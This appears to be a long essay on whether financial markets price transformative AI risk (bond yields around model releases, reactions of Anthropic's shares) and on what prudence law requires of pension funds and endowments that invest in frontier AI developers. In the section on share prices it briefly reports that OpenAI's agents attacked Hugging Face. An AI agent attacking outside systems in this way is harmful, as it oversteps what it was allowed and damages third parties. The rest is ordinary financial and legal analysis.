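In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Later movements in rates have not settled the question. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026) was partly about why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.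 Matthew Klein of the economics newsletter The Overshoot found that real yields were well below their level at the start of the 1990s productivity boom.

Low interest rates don't necessarily mean that investors expect little from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods that people badly want, they may save to buy them even if they expect to be rich. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could weaken the link between growth and rates, but expecting extinction would still raise rates, since there would be nothing left to buy.

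Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because people save more when they can't tell whether they will be rich or poor. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates investors' expectations from companies' spending on AI. Its model implies average long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a wide range around it. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. These figures depend on the assumed preferences, but they show how investors could expect enormous changes without pushing safe rates up much.

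Government policy also affects rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the argument of Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, that higher tariffs were pushing rates down. The real yield on ten-year American bonds rose from about −1% in late 2021 to about 2.5% in October 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. If investors expected 30% growth soon, the effect on rates would stand out even against movements of that size, so few investors can be expecting it. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add only one percentage point to rates, which could easily go unnoticed.

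### Bond yields around model releases

Researchers can avoid some of this by looking at days when investors learned something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses the release dates of new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, then compared the results with those for 5,000 random sets of dates.

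Bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Over the shorter window of 15 days on each side, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. The evidence is weaker over the longer window, where the figure is about 13%. An earlier version of the study, by Andrews and Farboodi, also found that yields fell, based on releases in 2023 and 2024.

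They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters brought forward their predicted date for general AI around 17 releases and pushed it back around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. Share prices of Nvidia and of the S&P 500 companies did not change consistently around either group.

The fall is the opposite of what growing fear of extinction would cause. In a simple model, it implies that with each release investors cut either their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of such abundance that money no longer mattered, by about 0.098 percentage points, or their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 2.93 points. Under that explanation, investors would have had to start in 2022 with an estimated yearly chance at least that high, or about one in four over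 a decade, and then become calmer as the models improved, which is hard to believe.

Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether changing beliefs about extinction could alone explain the bond price changes around the releases. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds worthless, so a change in that risk alone would move their prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds with nine or more years to run became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

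Some economists think yields fell because AI would make the American government richer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* points out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which makes government debt safer. By its estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points, far more than researchers observed. But the price of insurance against an American default didn't change much around the releases, and one would expect it to have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

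Other explanations concern who gains from AI. Wealthy shareholders save more of any extra money than other people do, and some of those savings go into bonds. People who own few shares may also save more if they think AI threatens their wages. Investors could also be more worried about a survivable disaster, as in Barro's theory. Andrews and Farboodi found that greater uncertainty played little part in their model, but they assumed that outcomes are smoothly spread, which leaves little room for rare disasters.

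Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that the pattern depends on which releases a researcher counts. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Over a window ending 15 days after release, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed models but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open ones. With the two groups combined, the effect was close to zero.

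Forecasters changed their predictions for general AI by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so beliefs about AI's abilities are unlikely to explain the difference. Investors might think open models spread profits more widely or lead more companies to borrow and invest. They might also think open models are more dangerous, which would fit the rise in yields. Björkegren accepts that the release dates may have coincided with other events that moved the market.

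### Share prices after incidents and warnings

The stock market's reaction to the safety news of mid-2026 is hard to test because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly listed at the time. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM, and Hubinger gave his estimate in support. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX were listed, but their other businesses would have hidden all but a very large effect on their share prices.

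Investors valued Anthropic at 20.5 times its annualised sales in the May funding round, before these events, and at about 18.5 times in the November offering, after them. The fall of about a tenth may reflect slightly more caution about safety, but multiples usually fall as a company grows and has less room to keep growing so fast. These figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The banks raised the price of Anthropic's shares above the range they had first proposed, even though its prospectus warned of catastrophe. Buyers may have ignored the warnings, cared only about their own losses, or learned nothing new from them. Dario Amodei had given his 25% estimate more than a year before, so people who took it seriously had already had time to decide what the shares were worth to them.

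The market fall of November 20 is also a poor test. Nvidia fell further than Anthropic that day, and Nvidia's leadership crisis is a simpler explanation than a sudden fear of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's shares then recovered, although public knowledge about the safety of its models seems to have changed little.

Price swings as large as Anthropic's would hide the effect of most incidents. Suppose an incident convinces investors that the yearly chance of an accident that ruins the company is 0.1 percentage points higher than they had thought. A share priced at 25 times its annual payout would fall to about 24.4 times, or by 2.4%. If the price typically moves by 5% a day for other reasons, nobody could identify that fall from a single incident. A researcher would need at least 18 similar incidents, on days when other news roughly cancelled out, to distinguish the average fall from chance.

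## What prudence law requires of pension funds and endowments

Share prices leave out most of the harm an AI catastrophe would do, but American trustees can usually rely on them. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), employees of a bank claimed that the managers of its retirement plan should have known from public information that the bank's shares were overpriced. The Supreme Court said that such claims are generally implausible, because a trustee has no particular reason to expect to outguess the market. A pension fund that pays the market price for Anthropic is therefore unlikely to lose a lawsuit claiming that the price was too high. It could still be liable if it bought without looking into the company first.

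Trustees owe their beneficiaries loyalty, which means acting only for them, and prudence, which means taking proper care. Judges and legislators have changed what counts as proper care several times.

### From one dead man's shares to lists of safe investments

John McLean, a Boston merchant, left $50,000 in trust in the 1820s. His widow was to receive the income, and after her death Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital would share what remained. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, which fell in value, and Harvard and the hospital wanted the trustees to make up the loss. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), the Massachusetts court refused. Justice Samuel Putnam wrote that no investment was completely safe ("Do what you will, the capital is at hazard") and that a trustee should manage the money as sensible people manage their own long-term savings,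 without speculating.

Other states were stricter. New York's highest court decided in *King v. Talbot* (1869) that trustees should generally keep to government bonds and mortgages, because they lost control of money they put into a company's shares. Many legislatures then drew up lists of permitted investments. A trustee who bought from the list was fairly safe from lawsuits, but beneficiaries could still lose to inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 70% between 1940 and 1948, so even a bond repaid in full and on time could leave them much poorer.

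Most states had abandoned their lists by the later twentieth century. New York's public pension funds, for example, still have one, along with a "basket" for investments that aren't on it. In 2022 the state raised the basket's limit from 25% to 35% of a fund's assets.

### The whole portfolio

Even without lists, courts kept judging investments one at a time. In 1974 New York's highest court said that gains elsewhere in a trust would not excuse an imprudent purchase, although it cleared the bank in that case.

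The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that summarises the law, dropped this approach in its 1992 Restatement. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form, requires courts to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio and its strategy. The Act doesn't prohibit any type of investment.

Suppose a $1 billion fund puts $5 million into an AI developer that fails, while the rest earns 7%. The fund still gains about $65 million. Under the older approach, a court could call the developer too speculative for a trust and make the trustee repay the $5 million. Under the 1994 act, the court would ask whether a 0.5% stake in a very risky company was reasonable for that fund.

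Judging a purchase by its effect on the whole portfolio can also count against it. PFA, the Danish pension company, turned down Anthropic partly because PFA already had so much money in technology. A trustee should consider what the fund would sell to pay for the shares. Suppose a serious accident would cut the value of a developer's shares by 80%, the largest technology companies' by 30% and a water company's by 5%. Moving 1% of the fund into the developer would add 0.5 percentage points to the fund's loss if the money came from the technology shares, and 0.75 points if it came from the water company.

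The 1994 act also requires trustees to diversify in most circumstances, but diversification cannot remove the risk of a loss that hits the whole market. The law can require only that the amount of such risk suit the beneficiaries. A plan for young workers, who have decades to recover, can bear more of it than a closed plan whose members have all retired.

### Process over outcome

Under the 1994 act, courts judge a trustee by what was knowable at the time of the decision. In the late 1980s the computer company Unisys put some of its employees' retirement savings into contracts with Executive Life, an insurer that failed in 1991. The employees sued, and the courts eventually cleared Unisys because it had investigated the insurer properly before buying the contracts.

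In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), trustees bought shares in their own company for the employees' plan at a price based on an appraisal more than a year old. The company's results had since fallen short of the appraiser's assumptions. A federal appeals court found that the trustees had failed in their duty even though they had meant well, because "a pure heart and an empty head are not enough".

This standard suits hard-to-measure risks fairly well because it doesn't require a precise estimate, but it also doesn't tell trustees how to decide without one. Two trustees who agree on a range of odds might reach different decisions, with one investing based on the midpoint and the other refusing because of the worst case. Both could satisfy a court if they recorded where the range came from and why they chose their decision rule.

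Courts also look at what other careful investors do, which makes it safer for trustees to do the same. A trustee who owns about as much Anthropic as other investors do will seldom have to explain it. One who owns none, or ten times as much, needs better reasons, even though the other investors know no more about the chance of a catastrophe.

### Which law applies to whom

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers the pension plans of private American employers. According to the Federal Register's *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020), ERISA requires fiduciaries to diversify investments to minimise the risk of large losses, unless it is clearly prudent not to. They must also act solely in the interest of the plan's members.

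The statute compares a trustee with a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters", as quoted in the Manhattan Institute's *Comment Letter to the DOL*. A trustee who knows nothing about AI can't use that as an excuse and has to learn, hire an adviser or avoid the investment.

ERISA does not cover state and city funds such as CalPERS. They follow state law, which often uses similar words.

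University endowments and many other charitable funds follow the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act of 2006, which every state except Pennsylvania has adopted. It uses the same whole-portfolio test, but it also tells managers to consider the charity's purpose and whether an asset has special value for that purpose, which gives a charity more discretion than a pension fund. A foundation set up to prevent catastrophes could refuse shares in a frontier developer because owning them conflicts with its work, while a medical charity might accept a lower return from a company whose models help it find drugs. A university with a general educational purpose would find either argument harder to make.

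The European Union's 2016 pensions directive, IORP II, also requires workplace pension funds to invest as a prudent person would, in the long-term interest of their members as a whole. National governments must let funds consider how their investments affect the environment and society. Funds must keep assets that do not trade on regulated markets to a prudent level, which affects a stake in OpenAI more than one in Anthropic. The directive covers only some of Europe's pension providers. Denmark regulates many of its pension companies as insurers, under a separate law with a similar prudence rule and its own capital charges.

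### What a trustee's file should contain

Courts judge how a trustee reached a decision, so the trustee's best defence is a written record made at the time, whether the decision was to buy or to refuse.

| | To justify buying | To justify refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A recent valuation, its main assumptions and a bad case | The most the fund would pay, and why |
| Other holdings | Total exposure to AI after the purchase | Exposure the fund already has without it |
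| A serious accident | What the fund would lose, and why it could bear that | Why the loss would be too large, or the likely return too small |
| Control | How far weak voting rights reduce the value | Which terms would have to change |
| Later review | What would make the fund sell | What would make it buy |

A buyer's valuation has to be recent. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, so a trustee who relied on a year-old appraisal would be in much the same position as the trustees in *Cunningham*. Trustees should also record who gave the advice and what they stood to gain. A forecast from a bank that is selling the shares is useful, but it needs checking against one from somebody who isn't.

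The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus make a careless purchase harder to defend, because a trustee can't claim that nobody could have foreseen an accident the company described in writing. A short note on which warnings the fund considered, and how much it could lose if each came true, would be enough to show that it had taken them seriously.

Trustees who decline to invest in a company are less likely to be sued, because missing out on one company seldom does a diversified fund much measurable harm. AkademikerPension's reasons for excluding SpaceX would document such a decision well in any jurisdiction, because the fund stated its maximum valuation, its objection to Musk's voting control and the terms on which it might reconsider.

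An ERISA trustee who refuses to invest in a frontier AI developer would need to cite dangers that threaten that company more than others. The possibility that AI might kill everyone would be a poor reason on its own, because extinction would make every investment worthless.

### Private AI companies in 401(k) plans

In an American 401(k) plan, workers invest their own accounts by choosing from a menu their employer puts together. Judging each investment as part of a whole portfolio protects the employer less here, because a worker could put everything into one option. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022) that offering plenty of good funds does not excuse offering a bad one.

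Most plans have avoided private companies, and employers have good reason to be cautious. National Law Review's *DOL Unveils Proposed Rule to Remove Restrictions on Alternative Investments* reported that workers had filed more than 500 lawsuits over fees since 2016 and that employers had paid over $1 billion in settlements.

On August 7, 2025, President Trump ordered the Labor Department to clarify how a plan could offer funds that include "alternative assets". The order defined these as private equity and private credit, real estate, digital assets, commodities, infrastructure projects and lifetime income strategies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties*. Five days later the department withdrew guidance that had discouraged private equity.

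The Department of Labor published its proposed rule, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives*, on March 31, 2026. The rule would give an employer a safe harbour, meaning that courts should presume the employer had been prudent, if it properly considered six factors: performance, fees, how easily savers can get their money out, how the fund values its assets, a suitable benchmark, and complexity.

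The safe harbour covers every kind of investment. Mondaq's *DOL Guidance On Plan Investment In Alternative Assets* concluded that it mostly matches current good practice. Mondaq's *A 401(k) Plan ‘Alternative’ Proposal* (2026) doubted that it would transform what plans offer, because the maxim that "prudence is process" still applies.

The Labor Department sent its final rule to the White House for review on November 5. *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) reported four days later that the text was still unpublished. The review is usually the last step before publication, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027, and could vote to overturn the rule. Trump could veto that, as President Biden did in 2023 when Congress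 tried to overturn the department's previous investment rule.

The new rule matters more for OpenAI and the private lenders that finance data centres than for Anthropic, whose publicly traded shares a plan can hold without it. Labor officials expect most of the new money to arrive through target-date funds, ready-made mixes of investments that many workers own by default. A worker could therefore end up with a small stake in OpenAI without noticing a new fund on the plan's menu.

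The most immediate problem could be getting money out. Investors in Blackstone's $77.2 billion private credit fund asked to redeem about 10% of its shares in the third quarter of 2026, and the fund agreed to buy back 5%. After an AI accident, far more investors would probably want to leave, and the manager would have no market price for valuing the remaining loans or shares.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in November that the Labor Department had not yet given employers or savers specific guidance on such basics. None of the six factors deals directly with catastrophic risk. An employer could consider it under performance or complexity, but could probably qualify for the safe harbour without mentioning it.

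### Does the duty cover risk to the whole economy?

A large, diversified fund's returns depend mostly on how the economy does, not on which companies it picked. Some lawyers and investors therefore conclude that trustees must also pay attention to risks that could damage every company at once. *A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), a study of 11 jurisdictions by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, concluded that investors generally have to consider trying to reduce such risks where doing so would help them meet their financial goals.

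Suppose a fund has $330 billion, as New York City's pension funds do, and holds 60% of it in shares. An AI accident that took 20% off the stock market would cost the fund about $40 billion, so lowering the yearly chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $40 million a year to it. On this argument, trustees could properly spend a few million on letters, research and votes if they had grounds to think this would achieve such a reduction. They would be protecting their own members' pensions, and everybody else would benefit as a side effect.

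Trustees would also have to count the benefits of AI. If slowing a developer down delayed medicines and raised costs for other companies, members would also lose money. A trustee who fears an accident and one who expects rapid growth could vote in opposite directions, and both could justify their votes by the effect on the whole economy.

Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff, in *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), argue that trustees may use social or environmental information to improve returns or reduce risk for beneficiaries, but may not use the fund to benefit other people. Roberto Tallarita, in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), argues that large fund managers owe a separate duty to each fund they run, so a manager can't sacrifice a technology fund's returns to protect the customers of its broad-market fund, even if that fund is much larger.

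American pension law also defines benefits narrowly. In *Dudenhoeffer*, the Supreme Court said that the benefits trustees must pursue are financial ones, such as retirement income. An ERISA trustee has no clear authority to put members' interest in staying alive ahead of their returns.

Courts have given mixed answers when trustees pursued wider aims:

- In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), an English judge ruled against union trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme who wanted to ban new overseas investments and investments in energy that competed with coal. He said the members' best interests were normally their best financial interests.
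- In 1989 Maryland's highest court let Baltimore make its pension funds sell companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The cost was only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year, and the court thought trustees could accept that.
- In *Spence v. American Airlines* (2025), a federal judge in Texas found that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty by letting the fund manager BlackRock pursue environmental and social goals with employees' retirement money. He did not find it imprudent, because its process matched what other large plans did, and he later found that the employees hadn't proved a financial loss.

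In *Wong v. NYCERS*, filed in 2023, several city employees sued three of New York City's pension funds over their decision to sell about $4 billion of fossil-fuel investments, arguing that the trustees had put climate goals ahead of members' returns. A state court dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding whether selling had been prudent. It found that the employees had lost nothing, because the city has to pay the promised pensions whatever the funds earn. The case therefore did not settle whether a large American fund may exclude an entire industry.

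The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), about a private company's pension plan. Members of funds that promise a fixed pension will therefore find it hard to challenge a decision to buy or refuse shares in an AI developer. Taxpayers or the employer carry much of the risk in these funds. Savers in 401(k) plans can sue most easily.

The Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022), the rule now in force, lets a trustee break a tie between two equally good investments by considering other benefits. On November 24, 2026, the department proposed abolishing that tiebreaker, according to Simpson Thacher's *DOL Proposes Rule To Remove References To ESG* (2026). The department doubts that real ties exist and fears that trustees use them as a pretext. The proposal would also stop employers from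 adding a fund to a plan's menu simply because workers want it.

Suppose two technology funds have the same fees and expected returns, but one presses developers to test their models more carefully. Under the 2022 rule, a trustee could choose that fund because the public would benefit. Under the proposal, the trustee would need a financial reason, such as a lower chance of lawsuits.

The proposal would also apply to voting and to meetings with companies, according to National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*. The department has treated voting as part of a trustee's duty since 1988, so a trustee who votes to delay a model already needs a reason tied to members' returns. Under the proposal, trustees could still weigh any social or environmental factor that they reasonably think affects risk and return. Economy-wide risk could qualify because it can cost members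 money, but the department's emphasis on financial purpose would probably make cautious trustees less willing to rely on it.

### When an index makes the choice

Trustees who invest in an index fund choose an index rather than assess each company, and the index's publisher sets the rules for adding companies. Courts and legal scholars widely accept index funds as prudent because they are cheap and diversified. But the Supreme Court held in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015) that trustees must keep monitoring their investments, so a careful trustee should notice when an index's rules change.

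Several index rules changed in 2026, as some of the largest companies ever to list prepared their offerings. In May, Nasdaq cut the waiting period for joining the Nasdaq 100 from at least three months to 15 trading days. *SpaceX is joining the Nasdaq 100. Here's what to know* (Towfighi, 2026) quotes an index specialist at TD Securities who said that providers had needed to check that their rules suited listings of this size. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its rules for the S&P 500, so a new company must still trade for at least a year before it can join.

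| Index | When SpaceX joined | When Anthropic joins |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI global indexes | Soon after its June debut | Close of November 30 |
| Russell 1000 | About a week after its debut | After the close on December 11, if it qualifies |
| Nasdaq 100 | July 7 | December 21 |
| S&P 500 | Not before June 2027 | Not before November 2027 |

FTSE Russell also sped up its process. A company can enter the Russell 1000 early if its tradable shares are worth at least $17.942 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut*, 2026). Anthropic sold more than five times that amount to the public. Its entry takes longer than SpaceX's did because it listed so close to the index providers' regular December reviews (Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*). CRSP, whose total-market index Vanguard's largest stock fund tracks,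 already admitted the largest newly listed companies after about a week of trading.

The S&P 500 also requires a company to have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. The year's wait gives investors several quarterly reports before the index funds buy. Savers in an S&P 500 fund are therefore waiting for more information about Anthropic, as PFA is, though most of them did not choose to. They still own part of Anthropic indirectly through the fund's shares in Amazon and Alphabet.

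Automatic buying by index funds doesn't always raise a company's share price on the day it joins an index. Funds with more than $800 billion track the Nasdaq 100, and Towfighi reported that SpaceX would make up about 1% of it, which implies purchases of roughly $8 billion. SpaceX's shares still fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined, according to Reuters. Traders know the date in advance, so many buy early and sell to the index funds on the day. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022), found that the average price jump for companies joining the S&P 500 had shrunk from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s.

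The forecasts for Anthropic are larger. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) reported that JPMorgan expects funds to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company joins the Nasdaq 100, where it would make up about 1.5% of the index. Berenberg, a German bank, expects purchases across all the main indexes to exceed $19 billion in the first month, about a fifth of what the public offering raised. If traders pushed the price up 5% before the Nasdaq funds bought, those funds would pay about $600 million extra. That is less than 0.1% of their assets, so few savers would notice.

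New York City's pension funds will own Anthropic through the Russell 3000, which includes every company in the Russell 1000. At $126 a share, the stock Anthropic sold to the public is worth about $142 billion, or about 0.2% of the index if the index is worth $70 trillion. If the city had $80 billion in funds that track the index, its stake would be about $160 million. That is more than 20 times the roughly $7 million it had before the listing, but only 0.05% of the pension funds' assets.

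The stake will probably grow without any further decision by the trustees. The public offering covered only about a twelfth of Anthropic's issued shares, and the main indexes give a company more weight as more of its shares become available to trade. When employees and early investors are free to sell, index funds will have to buy more, including any that invest for an institution that had asked Anthropic to wait.

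## Whether the treatment of small and early-stage firms is a fair guide

In the 1970s most American pension funds avoided start-ups, which had no track record. The funds now invest billions in start-ups, though they still can't predict which ones will fail. People who favour buying shares in frontier AI developers can reasonably ask why the same approach shouldn't work for those companies.

### The 1979 clarification

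After Congress passed ERISA in 1974, few pension managers knew whether a start-up could ever count as a prudent investment. Klesch (1977) warned in *Interpreting the Prudent Man Rule of ERISA* that this uncertainty was leading some funds to exclude emerging companies. Gompers and Lerner (1998) report in *What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?* that many funds avoided venture capital entirely because people believed a court could treat a single investment in a start-up as imprudent.

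Labor Department officials had already tried to reassure pension fund managers. *Prudence under ERISA*, also from 1977, summarised public statements in which staff said that the law did not confine funds to a short list of the largest corporations, and that managers should consider how each investment affected the risk of the whole portfolio. But these statements offered little protection in a lawsuit, and most funds held back.

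The department issued formal guidance in June 1979, after lobbying by the venture capital industry. Financial History (2024) quotes Ian Lanoff, who ran the department's pension programmes, as saying that shares in a small or new company might be riskier than those of a blue-chip company but "may be entirely proper under ERISA's prudence rule".

In a later article, *The Venture Capital Revolution* (2001), Gompers and Lerner reported that investors put $424 million into new venture funds in 1978, of which pension funds supplied 15%. Eight years later the total was more than $4 billion and pension funds supplied more than half, so their contribution had grown at least thirtyfold.

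The new guidance was one of several causes. Congress had cut the tax on capital gains in 1978, and the personal computer was creating new companies to invest in. Gompers and Lerner studied fundraising from 1972 to 1994 and found that the guidance and the tax both affected it. Because tax cuts also brought in more money from investors who paid no tax, such as pension funds, Gompers and Lerner concluded that lower taxes worked mainly by encouraging people to start companies.

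In 1994 the Department of Labor said that ERISA did not rule out venture capital and small businesses, even though investors might have less information about their risks and returns than about those of other assets. Trustees have therefore been allowed for decades under American pension law to buy investments without knowing how likely they are to succeed. But the department's 1979 guidance relied on diversification, so it is a good precedent only for investments whose failure would leave most of the fund unharmed.

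### The pull towards safe-looking shares

Some institutions remained wary of unfamiliar companies even when the law allowed them to invest. Del Guercio (1996), in *The distorting effect of the prudent-man laws on institutional equity investments*, found that bank managers, who were more exposed to lawsuits under the older prudence rules, tilted their portfolios significantly towards shares that courts regarded as prudent, while mutual fund managers did not. Both groups could buy the same shares, so the difference probably reflects the law more than the companies' prospects.

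*The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2010) used federal banking data from 1986 to 1997 and found that trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more in shares after their state adopted the prudent investor rule. This increase accounts for roughly 10% to 30% of the growth in their shareholdings over the period. Rising share prices and changing fashions presumably explain much of the rest.

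Cautious trustees see a start-up as risky because it is small, unprofitable and unknown. Anthropic is one of the most valuable companies in the world and is joining the main indexes, so the same caution could now lead them to favour it. They would be relying on its size and fame, which are not evidence that its models are safe.

### How venture capitalists choose companies

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The average firm looks at about 200 companies a year and invests in four. It spends 118 hours investigating each deal and calls ten references. When asked for the most important factor in choosing a company, 47% of firms named the founding team, and 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market.

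Formal calculation plays a smaller part. One firm in five does not forecast a company's cash flows, and 44% say they often make gut decisions. One reason is that forecasts are unreliable. Only 28% of the companies these firms back meet their projections.

Venture capitalists protect themselves by demanding high returns. Gompers and colleagues found that those who set a target want 31% a year on average, or 5.5 times their money. Early-stage investors want 7.5 times, and late-stage investors 3.2 times. At the offer price, Anthropic is valued at about $1.5 trillion. To return 3.2 times that, it would have to reach $4.8 trillion, more than Aswath Damodaran's best case of $4.04 trillion.

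Analysts valuing Anthropic used discount rates of 9.74% and 12%, so they seem to demand far less compensation for uncertainty than venture capitalists do. Part of the gap arises because the two groups forecast different things. A venture capitalist often starts from what a company will earn if its plans work, and needs a high target return to make up for the companies whose plans fail. An analyst who has already averaged in the bad outcomes can use a lower rate, but applying 12% to a forecast that assumes success leaves out the chance of failure.

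According to finance theory, investors should demand higher returns for risks that diversification cannot remove. The survey also found that only 5% of the venture capital firms do this, and 14% do the opposite. This mistake may not cost much in a portfolio of unrelated start-ups, but it would matter more with frontier AI, where the worst danger could affect every holding at once.

The respondents came mainly from the alumni lists of three leading business schools, a fellowship programme and a trade association, so they may be better than average at their jobs. They reported slightly more stock-market listings and slightly fewer failures than a commercial database recorded for them.

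### Making failure affordable

Venture investors expect to be wrong often, so they arrange their money in ways that keep each mistake cheap.

A pension fund typically puts a few percent of its assets into venture capital, as CalPERS does, so it could lose that entire investment and still pay its retirees.

**Many bets.** American Research and Development, founded in 1946, was the first modern venture capital firm. Almost half of its profits over 26 years came from the $70,000 it invested in Digital Equipment, a computer maker, in 1957. According to Gompers and Lerner, that stake grew to $355 million, about 5,000 times the investment.

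Successes on that scale are very rare, so an investor needs many chances to find one. In the venture capitalists' survey, 9% of exits (sales, listings and failures) returned more than ten times the money invested. If each investment independently had a 9% chance of doing this, a fund with 30 companies would have a 94% chance of at least one such success, compared with 38% for a fund with five. There are only about five main American frontier developers, and their fortunes are closely linked, so nobody can spread money across frontier AI the way a venture fund does across start-ups.

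An investor can raise the expected profit on a risky start-up by paying in stages. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. The investor's stake will be worth $60 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Paying everything at once gives an expected profit of 0.2 × 60 − 10 = $2 million. Now suppose $2 million is enough to build a prototype, which has a 40% chance of working, and that the start-up has a 50% chance of success if it does. If the investor pays the other $8 million only once the prototype works, the expected cost falls to 2 + 0.4 × 8 = $5.2 million, and the expected profit rises to $6.8 million.

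Funding in stages helps because failures show up early, before much money is spent. Drug development is the best example. A new drug must pass several rounds of human trials, and only about one in ten that enter them reaches the market. The trials test for the harm that people fear, and a regulator can stop the drug before the public takes it. Some AI developers receive money in instalments, but commercial milestones mostly show whether customers are buying, so a developer could pass every milestone with a model that later causes a disaster.

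Venture capitalists bargain hard over the terms that protect them if things go wrong. Gompers and colleagues asked venture capitalists how willing they were to negotiate twelve of these terms. They were least flexible about the right to invest in later rounds, the right to get their money back before other shareholders, and protection against a later fall in the share price. Board control was also among the six terms they were less willing to negotiate, and it mattered most to healthcare investors.

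These rights affect who runs a company. Earlier research cited in the survey found that only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they list. When Anthropic listed, a founder was chief executive and the founders held voting control, so its public shareholders have far less power than a venture fund usually has over a company of 20 people.

A venture fund usually holds back part of its money to support its best companies later, and pension funds that invest in it expect to lose some of the rest. Banks are more precise and set aside money for expected losses loan by loan. A bank that lends $100 million to small firms, expects 4% to default and thinks it can recover 60% of each bad loan will plan for a loss of $100 million × 0.04 × 0.4 = $1.6 million. This calculation requires a known default rate, and nobody knows the equivalent probability for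 a catastrophic AI accident.

### Returns once the failures count

Venture capital returns look better than they are when only companies with public results are counted. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) illustrates this with an extreme case. If every start-up listed as soon as its value had grown tenfold, every recorded listing would show a tenfold gain, however many other start-ups had failed or not yet listed.

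Cochrane, then at the University of Chicago, used records of 16,613 funding rounds at 7,765 companies between 1987 and June 2000. He estimated how likely a company of a given value was to go public, be acquired, raise more money or close. He then used the speed at which companies left the sample to estimate the returns of all of them, including those still private.

The average logarithmic return, which is close to the growth rate of a typical investment, fell from 108% a year to 15%, about the same as the S&P 500's return in that period. The ordinary average fell from 698% to 59%. It stayed well above 15% because a few very large gains raise it. If half the investments grow fivefold and half shrink to a fifth, the typical result is no gain, but the average result is 2.6 times the original investment.

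Cochrane also found that market movements explained only about 7.5% of the variation in a single venture's returns. The rest was specific to the company, with a yearly standard deviation of about 86%. If those company-specific risks are independent, his figures imply that the standard deviation falls from about 89% for one venture to roughly 32% for a portfolio of 20 and 27% for a portfolio of 100. Diversification can remove all but the part that comes from the market, about 25%.

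The smallest Nasdaq shares had average returns and volatility about as high as those of start-ups in those years. Cochrane concluded that little about venture capital is special. A fund that already holds tiny listed companies therefore has some experience with this sort of risk.

Economists still disagree widely about the size of the returns, even though venture capital has produced thousands of successes and failures. *Risk and return characteristics of venture capital-backed entrepreneurial companies* (2014) used a different correction from earlier work and found markedly lower returns in excess of the market, and higher risk. *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023) used nearly 120,000 observations from 2010 to 2022 and estimated an expected return of around 38% a year.

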